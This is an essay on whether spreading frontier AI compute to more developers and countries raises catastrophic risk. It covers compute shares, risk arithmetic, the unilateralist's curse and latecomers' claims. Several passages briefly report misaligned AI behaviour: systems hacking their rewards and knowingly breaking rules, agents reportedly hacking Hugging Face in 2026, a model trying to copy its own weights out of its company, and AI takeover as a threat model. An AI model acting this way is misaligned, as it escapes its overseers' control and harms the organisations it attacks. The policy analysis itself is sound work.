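# Does sharing frontier AI compute more equally raise the risk of catastrophe?

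## What a share of compute is, and how it differs from a share of carbon

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They count it in arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) or in specialised chips. A few companies in a few countries hold most of it. Many governments, UN bodies and researchers want compute, or the gains from it, spread more evenly across the world. The question is whether spreading frontier compute, the compute behind the most capable systems, would raise the risk of a catastrophe that harms everyone, including the people the sharing was meant to help.

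Climate negotiators have argued over a similar division for decades. A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit while keeping warming under a chosen limit. The gas stays in the air long enough for winds to mix it through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a Belgian steelworks warms the planet as much as a tonne from Kenyan buses. Write e₁, e₂ and so on for each country's emissions, and the climate damage D depends on their sum alone:

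D = f(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

Moving a tonne of carbon from one country's allowance to another's does not change the damage to the climate. Negotiators can therefore set the total on grounds of safety and then divide it on grounds of fairness. For example, they could allot equal amounts per person, or give more to countries that emitted little in the past or to those that need cheap energy to escape poverty.

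A compute budget, meaning a fixed total of compute that a global agreement would divide among countries or developers, looks much like a carbon budget on paper. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why such a budget could be written. Officials can count compute, sellers can withhold chips because they are physical things, and a chip that is busy with one job is not free for another. By contrast, anyone who gets hold of data, algorithms or trained models can copy them. "A share of compute" therefore has a definite meaning that "a share of algorithms" lacks.

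The sum is what fails to carry over. The risk R from compute depends on the whole list of holdings:

R = g(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Two lists with the same total can carry different risks, and the formula does not determine which is safer.

### What a holder can do with compute

Developers use compute to train a model, to run it, often in many copies at once, and to carry out the experiments that lead to the next model. Training takes the largest single block of computation. As training compute grows, performance improves fairly predictably and costs rise. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) cites estimates of $78 million of compute for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, though newer models have long since overtaken both. The paper adds that using more compute when running a model also improves its results on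 mathematics and general reasoning.

A holder with a very large stock can therefore build a system that nobody else has, run it at scale and use it to work on its successor. A holder with a small stock can run somebody else's model, adapt it, or train something narrow. The last chip in a huge cluster may be the one that makes a frontier training run possible, while the same chip in a university basement does nothing of the kind. No tonne of carbon behaves like that. (A small stock is no proof of harmlessness, though. Sastry and colleagues note that specialised systems have shown impressive abilities on far less compute than frontier ones.)

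The risk from compute depends on how many holders have enough to build frontier systems, and dividing a fixed total into smaller shares might raise or lower that number. It also depends on how careful those holders are, how well they guard against theft, and how closely a competent government supervises them. Holders also react to each other. When developers race to be first, each gains by cutting caution. Emitters compete too, but a rival's emissions give nobody a reason to make their own tonne more harmful. Because the way compute is divided affects the risk, the people dividing it cannot settle safety first and fairness afterwards. None of this shows that an unequal split is safer, since a holder with nearly all the compute might use it to seize power.

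The analogy also fails over time, because physics limits the carbon budget, whereas the supply of compute is growing fast and only an agreement could limit it. According to *AI chips*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Sastry and colleagues stress that better algorithms and hardware also lower the cost of reaching any given level of capability. An allowance that is too small to train a dangerous system today may therefore be more than enough in a few years.

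### Developers, latecomers and two kinds of risk

A frontier developer is an organisation that can build, by its own decision, AI systems about as capable as the best in existence. This includes a company that rents its chips, as long as it chooses what to train on them, but excludes a bank or ministry that uses a frontier model through someone else's interface.

A latecomer is a country that has no frontier developer but wants one, or wants the powers that come with one. Latecomers are not all poor. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxes on the use of AI, borrows a distinction between a "Compute North", whose governments have authority over advanced chips, and a "Compute South", which must rent them. It places France and the United Arab Emirates in the North, although their developers, Mistral and G42, are second-rank. A policy for latecomers may therefore help these two countries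 a good deal without helping Malawi at all.

Catastrophic risk means the probability of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or an irreversible seizure of power. Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one such catastrophe occurs, whichever developer causes it. If n developers posed independent risks p₁ to pₙ, then

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

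For illustration, if three developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be just under 3%. The risks are probably not independent, since developers copy each other's methods and watch each other's speed. But the combined risk is still the right thing to measure, because a catastrophe caused by one developer would kill people however safe the others had been.

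### Three things to share

"Sharing AI" can mean several different policies. Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, use the term benefit sharing for efforts to widen international access to AI's economic or broader societal gains. They sort those efforts by what changes hands:

- Development resources: compute, technical talent, data, and knowledge of training methods.
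- Access to systems: applications, programming interfaces through which customers send requests to a model, and models that anyone can download.
- Financial proceeds: part of the companies' profits or of the tax revenue, which could reach people as cash, as equity in AI companies or through a global development fund.

Only development resources can directly create a new frontier developer. A country with cheap access to the world's best model can use it in every clinic and still be unable to build the next one. A country with a share of the profits can try to buy chips, but it needs a willing seller.

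The boundaries between these categories are somewhat blurry. Dennis and colleagues class open-source models under access, yet a person who downloads a model's trained parameters (an open-weight model) can modify it and keep it permanently, which gives them much more control than sending questions to a company's server. Within development resources, a grant of cloud computing also differs from a shipment of chips, because the provider can adjust or withdraw the grant, while chips are much harder to get back once shipped.

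### Who holds compute now

The United States holds most of the world's AI compute by every recent count. The newest, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), draws on customs records and finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Other counts differ mostly because they measure different things. In 2025 Epoch AI compared the performance of clusters of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) adds up the electrical capacity of data centres that could be identified as AI-oriented, and projects the total to 2030 from companies' disclosed plans. The United States had 67% of this capacity in 2024. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) relays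 figures from a Microsoft report that appear to cover data centres of every kind.

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute since 2022, by where it ended up | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Performance of processor clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| Power capacity of AI-oriented data centres, expected by 2030 | 73% | 5% | *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* |
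| Power capacity of data centres in general | about 54% | about 32% | Campus Technology |

The shares in the last row are calculated from 53.7 gigawatts for the United States and 31.9 for China, which together make up about 86% of the world total. China therefore has plenty of buildings and electricity but comparatively few leading chips. Any figure for China is uncertain, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" by the end of 2025, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. The 5% for 2030 also counts only disclosed plans, so it is probably too low.

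National shares also hide the difference between hosting chips, owning them and using them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of these systems remotely. Nor does location determine ownership, since American companies build data centres abroad. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use to train and run their models, and rent it mainly from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If one of them opens a data centre in a latecomer country and rents it to a laboratory in San Francisco, that country hosts more compute but does not gain a frontier developer.

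Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Much of the rest probably goes to less advanced language models, to the systems that choose what people see on social media, and to work in fields such as biology and robotics. Compute therefore differs from carbon in another way, because a regulator who knows how much compute a country has still does not know whether anyone there is using it to build frontier AI.

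The number of countries with a frontier developer depends on how loosely we read "about" in the definition. On a strict reading, only the United States has one. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 was developed there, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted mainly the United States and China as "frontier AI states", with companies in France, Canada and the UAE trying to join them.

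Looser tests of which countries have frontier models give higher counts. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that seven countries have a model among the top 200, namely the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) credits both South Korea and the UAE with top-tier models. Microsoft figures reported by Campus Technology put China's best model 5.3 months behind the frontier and South Korea's 5.9 months behind, so any cut-off that includes China will include South Korea or only narrowly exclude it. Including South Korea seems too generous, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts only 5 notable models from South Korea in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States and 30 from China, and "notable" is a wider category than "frontier". Canada, France,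 Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. The sensible working count is two countries, the United States and China, with China a few months behind.

### Giving compute and denying it

Because so few firms make the chips and the machines that produce them, a handful of governments can decide which countries receive compute. Sastry and colleagues distinguish two ways of using that power. "Positive redistribution" ensures that particular countries have compute, to promote global equity or sustainable development. "Negative redistribution" makes compute harder to get for particular countries, such as geopolitical rivals or states that fail to regulate AI. American export controls on advanced chips are a current example of negative redistribution.

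Giving is the harder of the two in practice. A large data centre needs specialists, a lot of electricity and often water, so Sastry and colleagues doubt that simply setting chips aside for poorer countries would work well for now. They suggest reserving some existing capacity for those countries at subsidised prices while longer programmes build local skills and infrastructure.

The two policies also conflict. A government worried about misuse would prefer compute to go to states that can police its use. Those tend to be richer states, so a safety requirement would mostly exclude poor ones. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this tension, and add that some states in the Global South could administer such rules well. They also say that spreading compute across many more states might make it harder to reach international agreement on its responsible use. Climate negotiators don't face this choice,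 because a tonne of carbon does the same harm to the atmosphere whichever country emits it.

There are three competing proposals. The first is to keep the number of frontier developers small, on the grounds that each additional one is another possible source of catastrophe. The second is to spread frontier capability to latecomer countries, so that they do not have to depend on the goodwill of the current leaders. The third is to concentrate frontier development in a single project, or very few, and share the benefits with everyone else.

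## The case that more frontier developers mean more danger

People who want few frontier developers can argue that a new one would add danger even if every developer were as careful as today's best and wanted only what is good for the world. It would bring another chance of an accident, another group of managers who might misjudge a dangerous step, and another party for the rest to negotiate with, inspect and protect from thieves. Racing between developers might make these problems worse, but they would exist without it.

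More people support this view in part than in full. Among prominent writers, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, come closest to full support in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want governments to treat advanced AI chips much like enriched uranium, but to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states rather than from latecomers in general. Sastry and colleagues tentatively suggest that each additional frontier developer may carry its own safety and security risks. In online discussions of AI risk, some people go further and hope that the United States and China will agree that only they may build the most dangerous systems.

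### One failure is enough

If each of n developers has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe over some period, and their failures are independent, the formula for aggregate risk shortens to

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, the aggregate risk rises from just under 3% for three developers to 9.6% for ten. (A lone developer that ran a 1% risk every year would also reach 9.6% after ten years, so keeping developers few slows the build-up of risk without stopping it.)

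Most of that increase depends on the failures being independent. If they were perfectly correlated, so that either every developer failed or none did, ten developers would be no more dangerous than one. In the middle case in the table below, half of each developer's 1% risk comes from a flaw they all share and half from its own mistakes.

| Frontier developers | Independent failures | Half of the risk shared | All of the risk shared |
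|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1.0% |

Which column is most accurate depends on how the catastrophe happens. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum name four routes: a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse of systems that obey their owners, a gradual takeover by obedient systems, and an accumulation of harms. They treat these as independent risks that add up even for a single developer, and they note that a technical fix for AI systems' goals would remove only the first.

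A takeover by systems with the wrong goals probably belongs towards the right of the table, because leading developers train their systems in similar ways. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a weakness in reinforcement learning, a central training method that rewards a system for behaving as its trainers want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward, and some knowingly break rules to do so. The paper's evidence includes reports on the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If the fault lies in a method that every developer uses, a second developer mostly takes the same risk as the first rather than adding a separate one.

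Many companies also share some security weaknesses. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a single previously unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects.

Misuse risk looks more independent across developers, since one company may screen its customers badly while another screens them well. The risks from an employee with a grievance, a badly configured test or a boss who wants to use the company's systems to seize power are also mostly specific to one company. The formula fits gradual takeovers and accumulated harms poorly, because they may not result from any single developer's failure.

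These placements are guesses, since nobody seems to have measured how far catastrophic failures would coincide across developers. If they are roughly right, they are awkward for anyone whose main fear is a takeover by misaligned AI, because the number of developers matters least for that danger unless the newcomers use different methods or continue after the others have stopped.

### The most optimistic judgement decides

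Well-meaning developers can also do harm because they disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate aerosols into the air. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, which changes the climate for the whole world. The unilateralist's curse is this tendency for the most optimistic party to decide for everyone.

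In their model, a proposed step has a true value V, which counts the good and the harm to everybody. Nobody knows V, so each party estimates it with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero.

As an AI example, suppose a developer has a model that could help design pathogens and could publish its weights (the trained parameters). Say that publication has a true value of −1, and that each developer's estimate of this value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A developer publishes by mistake only if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. If three developers each have such a model, the chance that at least one publishes is 40%. With five developers it is 58%, and with ten it is 82%.

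Nobody in this example is selfish or biased. If the ten developers averaged their estimates, they would probably get close to the truth, and adding an eleventh would help. But each can act alone, so the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and the highest of eleven estimates tends to be further above the truth than the highest of ten.

The arithmetic is the same as in the previous section, except that p is now the chance of one particular misjudgement. A mistaken release is one way a developer can fail, so adding the curse to the 9.6% would be double counting. The curse explains why good intentions do not bring p down to zero.

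The unilateralist's curse applies to steps that one party can take alone and that affect everyone. Publishing model weights is a clear case because nobody can recall the copies. A strict national regulator helps inside its own country, but Bostrom and colleagues observe that deferring to national law creates the same problem between nations, since the most optimistic nation is the most likely to allow the step. A latecomer that gains both a frontier developer and its own regulator, rather than renting access to somebody else's model, therefore adds one more government whose optimism could be enough to allow such a step.

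Critics have two good replies. The first, from the forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, is that people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. Bostrom and colleagues accept this and calculate how cautious they should be. If proposals are as likely to be good as bad, and their values vary about as much as the errors in judging them, each of two parties should act only if it estimates a proposal's value above 0.54, and each of four only above 1. But this requires every developer to know roughly how many others could take the step, and to be modest enough to apply the higher threshold. Companies with a product to sell seem unlikely to meet both conditions.

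The other reply is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites a concession in the original paper that past progress often came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with his clearance presumably would not have. They answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have made unilateral action rarer in the past than it should have been. A record of bold steps that people survived is also a poor guide to steps that could end in catastrophe.

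Still, Bostrom and colleagues propose that the parties defer to each other, for instance by accepting a majority vote, and do not conclude that fewer parties should be able to act. In their five-party model, a vote removes most of the loss. They also describe how, in 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975. A large number of parties can therefore restrain themselves if they can reach an agreement and keep it.

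### More parties to bind, inspect and protect

An agreement to limit dangerous training runs is harder to reach when more governments must consent. If everyone must agree, the most reluctant party decides the outcome, as happens with vetoes in the UN Security Council. If each developer's government were 90% likely to accept a limit, independently of the rest, the probability that all would accept would be 81% with two governments and only 35% with ten. A treaty could take effect without the holdouts, but one of them could then carry out the training run that the others had given up.

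Sastry and colleagues also argue that a company that pauses development alone may achieve nothing, because its rivals need not follow. A rule that bound everyone would solve this, but they see reason to doubt that one could span rival blocs. Without measuring either effect, they warn that compute in many more states could hinder coordination, but also suggest that wider access in the Global South might make AI development there more visible and so help international governance.

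Checking compliance is hard even between two countries. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that our assessments of what it can do are imprecise. If every government insisted on checking all the others itself, the number of pairs would rise from one with two governments to ten with five and 45 with ten. A common inspectorate could avoid most of that work, but it would still need access to each additional country, and one refusal might revive everyone's suspicions.

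The same problem arises within a country. Regulators could require a safety case, a structured argument from the developer that its system is acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists conditions that make such a requirement suitable, including that there are few developers and that they can afford to comply. It finds that only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, but that this may change. If there were many more, a regulator might not have time to read each safety case closely.

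The strongest reason to worry about an extra developer seems to be the theft of model weights. Thieves look for the weakest target, and a single successful theft can spread the weights to many people. A new developer therefore lowers everyone's protection if its security is worse than that of the least secure existing developer, but may change little if its security is better.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the fullest version of the security argument. They think great powers can deter each other from bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. But they argue that terrorists and pariah states are less predictable, so governments must deny them the capability itself. They think the logic of nuclear non-proliferation applies to AI because chips, like uranium, are physical, hard to make and closely tied to the power of what is built with them. They cite analyses that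 find a correlation of more than 95% between the compute behind a model and its performance on standard tests.

Their proposals cover both chips and models. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips and the recipient, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would compare the chips on site with the declared stock, and the chips could check their location and shut down if someone had smuggled them across a border. Companies would guard their weights against terrorists and insiders who want to publish them. Governments would agree to ban the release of weights for any model with the skills of an expert virologist because, once public, those weights would be "irreversibly proliferated".

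This argument supports a narrower conclusion than "keep frontier developers few", because a company in Seoul or Paris with good security is not a terrorist group. Hendrycks and colleagues call their plan a "Multipolar Strategy", and they oppose a bid for monopoly by a single project because they expect rivals to attack the project. They also think that no company can realistically keep its secrets from a superpower's spies, and that trying would drive away foreign talent.

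Their argument supports limiting the number of developers only if we add that each legitimate developer is another place from which weights can leak and chips can disappear. That is plausible, but the added risk depends on how well the newcomer guards its weights and chips. Their system of deterrence may also work better with few powers, although they do not say so. Any rival may sabotage a project it finds intolerable, so each additional power able to do so could start a conflict by mistaking a harmless data centre for a threat.

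### When a newcomer makes the others safer

One objection to counting developers is that some have a much lower p than others. A newcomer might also lower everyone else's p by finding faults, checking claims or publishing safety research.

Suppose three developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 2.97%. Adding a more careful fourth developer, with a 0.2% risk, raises the total to 3.16% if nothing else changes. But if the fourth developer's research cuts each of the others' risks from 1% to 0.9%, the total is 2.87%, which is lower than it was with three developers.

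When the risks are small, a newcomer makes the world safer if its own risk is smaller than the total reduction it causes in the other developers' risks. The careful newcomer only has to cut each of the three existing risks by about 7%. A newcomer with a 1% risk of its own would have to cut each by about a third, which is a lot to expect of an average company. The more developers there already are, the smaller the cut needed in each one's risk, because one good piece of safety research can help them all.

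Sastry and colleagues suggest that each additional developer adds risk, but they also raise the possibility that several institutions making parallel "bets" on safety and security may innovate faster than one, and may share some of the results. Developers can also learn from failures. *Safety Cases* (2024) rejects the simple formula for risks from several parts of an AI deployment, partly because developers react to failed attempts. If they catch a system competently trying to copy its own weights out of the company, they will probably watch all similar systems more closely, and the next attempt will be less likely to succeed. A near miss at one company could similarly protect the others if the company tells them about it.

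People who favor having few frontier developers can answer that much of this help does not require another one. An auditor can examine a model without being able to build the next one, and Sastry and colleagues mention a publicly funded project devoted only to AI safety. This answer is good for auditing but weaker for research that requires experiments on frontier systems, because outsiders then depend on the companies they are meant to check.

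A second answer is that nobody can determine p from a company's application for chips. Sastry and colleagues call allocating compute a blunt tool because it depends on reliable information, in advance, about who is likely to do good or harm with it. Limiting the number of developers spares governments from judging each newcomer, but it favours the companies that arrived first, even though being early is not evidence of a low p.

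## The case for spreading frontier capability to latecomers

Latecomers object that a limit on the number of frontier developers would reward whoever arrived first. People who want frontier capability spread more widely make a moral claim, that latecomer countries have a right to it, and a safety claim, that spreading it need not make a catastrophe more likely. Someone could accept either claim without accepting the other.

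### A right to capability

The moral claim starts from international law. Article 1 of both 1966 UN human rights covenants states that all peoples have a right of self-determination and may freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development. In 1986 the UN General Assembly declared development a human right, with the United States casting the only vote against. None of these texts mentions AI, so the argument needs a further step. A country that runs its courts, schools and army on a system it cannot inspect, change or keep does not fully govern itself, because whoever can switch the system off has power over the country.

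*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including AI. It opens with the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while women and babies died in births that forceps might have made safer. One of the paper's five arguments rests on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Another is that inventors owe something back because they draw on knowledge that people all over the world built up over centuries.

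This entitlement falls short of a right to frontier capability. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat the right to benefit from a technology as separate from any right to a say in how it is governed. They accept that some restrictions on sharing knowledge may be necessary when a technology could do great harm as well as good, and suggest that people could benefit through tools and services instead. A family in Malawi could therefore receive everything Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue for from a model that a company in California trains and controls. Their argument from human rights is also weaker once people can meet their basic needs, so it supports Malawi's claim far more strongly than France's.

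The rest of the case for spreading frontier capability has to come from self-determination. Even if the Chamberlens had attended every difficult birth in England at a fair price, mothers would still have depended on one family's goodwill. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention in a footnote the idea that spreading technology can reduce the risk of such domination.

Latecomers can also object to who is asking them to hold back. American and Chinese companies built the systems that now cause alarm, and did not ask the rest of the world for permission. If the American and Chinese governments then cite the danger to keep others out, they turn a risk their own companies created into a lasting advantage. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose contributors are mostly from Chinese institutions, makes a related charge against export controls.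 It says they reflect a "zero-sum game mindset" that leaves countries less able and less willing to help govern AI safety.

The complaint seems fair, but it does not show that another developer would be safe, since a self-serving warning can still be true. It is a better argument for requiring concessions from the incumbents, who could accept limits on their own training runs or compensate the countries they ask to stay out. The incumbents also have a practical reason to take the complaint seriously, because governments that regard a limit as a trick will not help enforce it.

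### Dependency or weakness

Abecassis, Barry and 27 colleagues, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, propose a specific new frontier developer in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). They write about "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing infrastructure but not enough to stay at the frontier alone.

They think these countries must choose between "dependency" and "weakness". A country that adopts American or Chinese systems depends on a foreign state, which could copy its sensitive data, withhold the best models or threaten to cut off service. A country that limits its use of those systems to avoid this may fall behind in productivity, science and military power. The gap could widen quickly if the leaders' systems speed up the development of their successors.

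A country can buy from several suppliers or download an open-weight model that no foreign company can switch off, which makes the choice less stark. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes many countries as choosing between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that open models trail the best closed ones, although they put the lag at three months in one passage and more than six in another. Licences can also restrict what users do with a model, as Meta's does for most military purposes. Their best reply is that governments will probably stop companies from publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough. This is a problem for people who want few frontier developers, because the better governments prevent dangerous releases, the more everyone else must depend on those few.

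They propose that the bridge powers build frontier models together, in a partnership like the aircraft maker Airbus or the physics laboratory CERN. Pooling saves money because developing a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty, and members can split the bill. The cost of running the model rises with the number of people who use it, so each country can pay for its own use.

That bill is growing fast. Abecassis and colleagues project that from 2025 to 2028, the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion, and the cost of the leading cluster's hardware from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They warn that these figures are rough. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier must also pay for many experiments and repeated training runs. In their view, no bridge power could sustain this spending alone without something like a wartime economy.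 Ten members sharing the 2028 cluster equally would each pay about $2 billion for the hardware.

Pooling would therefore add one frontier developer rather than ten. The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than its member countries, and appointed leaders would run it under the members' oversight. If every developer had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, adding a fourth to an existing three would raise the aggregate risk from just under 3% to 3.9%. Adding ten separate national programmes instead, if countries could afford them, would raise it to 12.2%.

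The number of developers could still rise later. Abecassis and colleagues leave the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish the weights, and they want members to share research findings and industrial secrets. A rich member could take that knowledge home and start its own programme. If the partnership kept weights and methods in a few secure buildings, it would be more likely to remain a single developer, but each member would depend on it for access. Letting members do more alone would therefore strengthen their sovereignty but make it less certain that the project adds only one developer.

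The project would also remain vulnerable to US government decisions because, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, sufficient computing power in practice means American-made chips. Their evidence also slightly overstates the available talent. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but this includes people who left their home countries long ago and may not want to return.

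Countries too poor or too small to be bridge powers would gain less, because they would still be customers. But they would have one more supplier, and it might find it harder to cut anyone off than a single state would, because its members would have to agree.

### What governments have asked for

Most official requests from latecomers are much more modest. In February 2026, participants in the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopted a declaration endorsed by 90 countries, including the United States and China, as well as the European Union and a UN agricultural fund (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The participants recognised the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to obtain, encouraged cooperation on training workers and spoke well of open-source applications. They only took note of a voluntary, non-binding charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI. They did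 not ask in the declaration for the capacity to train frontier models.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

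According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an abstract of the co-chairs' summary, the chairs saw growing agreement that countries need "capacity, not access alone". They also thought that gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop and govern AI as well as benefit from it. Capacity in this sense means more than cheap subscriptions to someone else's chatbot, but it doesn't have to mean frontier capability. A country can develop a crop-disease model or test a foreign system without being near the frontier.

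The South Centre, an intergovernmental policy organisation of developing countries, made firmer demands. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called for national control over training data, compulsory sharing of knowledge and technology, and a Global Fund on AI to help pay for infrastructure. If that sharing included the methods behind the best models, the South Centre would be asking for part of what a frontier developer needs. But it paired this demand with technical assistance, and it argues for open-source AI on the grounds of local applications, languages and freedom from any one supplier.

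China's proposals are partly offers from a country that already has advanced AI. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI as an "international public good". A translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, includes promises to speed up the building of data centres and computing power worldwide. China would also support countries, especially in the Global South, in developing AI "suited to their national conditions". That sounds more like help with local applications, such as a good Lao-language assistant, than help building rivals to China's best models.

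In July 2026, countries including Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia joined China in founding a body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the body's objectives. China has its own reasons to offer this access, since it gains users for its models and allies against American export controls.

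Civil society made the request closest to frontier training. CADE describes a statement proposing a "CERN for AI", a global public computing facility with a network of research centres that would give access to innovators and researchers from developing countries. It could perhaps train frontier models if governments made it large enough, but a single shared facility would probably add one developer at most.

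Latecomer governments and UN bodies have asked mainly for access, skills, money and ordinary amounts of compute. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) make similar requests from a Southeast Asian perspective in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*. They want regulators who can evaluate a frontier model, judges and auditors with the right training, and tests in local languages. Meeting these requests would not create another frontier developer.

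However, these documents may understate what some governments want. Governments are unlikely to demand a competitor to American and Chinese companies in a text that both the United States and China must accept, and a country that wants one can fund its own company without asking the UN. Meeting requests for open-source AI also carries some risk, even if no new developer appears. The risk is small if the requests are for small language models and large if they are for frontier models.

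### Resilience instead of restriction

The best safety argument for spreading capability comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue against non-proliferation policies, which limit how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI through measures such as export controls, licences to build models and bans on open weights.

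The first objection to the licences is that governments could not enforce them for long. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and states can easily afford training. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch more and more data centres, and criminals would ignore the licences.

In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They say publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, so restriction may delay the spread of frontier capability by no more than a few months.

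Hendrycks and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and treat AI chips like uranium. The two sides are partly addressing different problems. A country needs a huge number of chips to keep up with the frontier, so chip controls can do a lot to stop new developers from reaching it. They do much less to stop the spread of any particular capability, such as helping to design a pathogen, because building it takes fewer chips every year.

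Narayanan and Kapoor also think restriction creates single points of failure. If thousands of applications run on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines that ran Windows. A world that relies on keeping a capability secret is also badly prepared if the weights leak. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees have the deep access that some safety research needs.

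The argument about shared flaws is compatible with the argument that one failure is enough, though they seem opposed. Suppose any model has a 1% chance of a disastrous flaw. If everyone uses one model, there is a 1% chance that everyone is exposed. If ten equally popular models fail independently, the chance that at least one has such a flaw rises to 9.6%, but each failure exposes only a tenth of users, and the chance that all ten fail together is almost zero. The average number of people exposed is the same in both cases. Variety is therefore safer when the harm stays with a model's own users and society can cope with small failures better than large ones, but more dangerous when a single failure can harm everyone. A newcomer that copies the leaders' training methods adds little variety.

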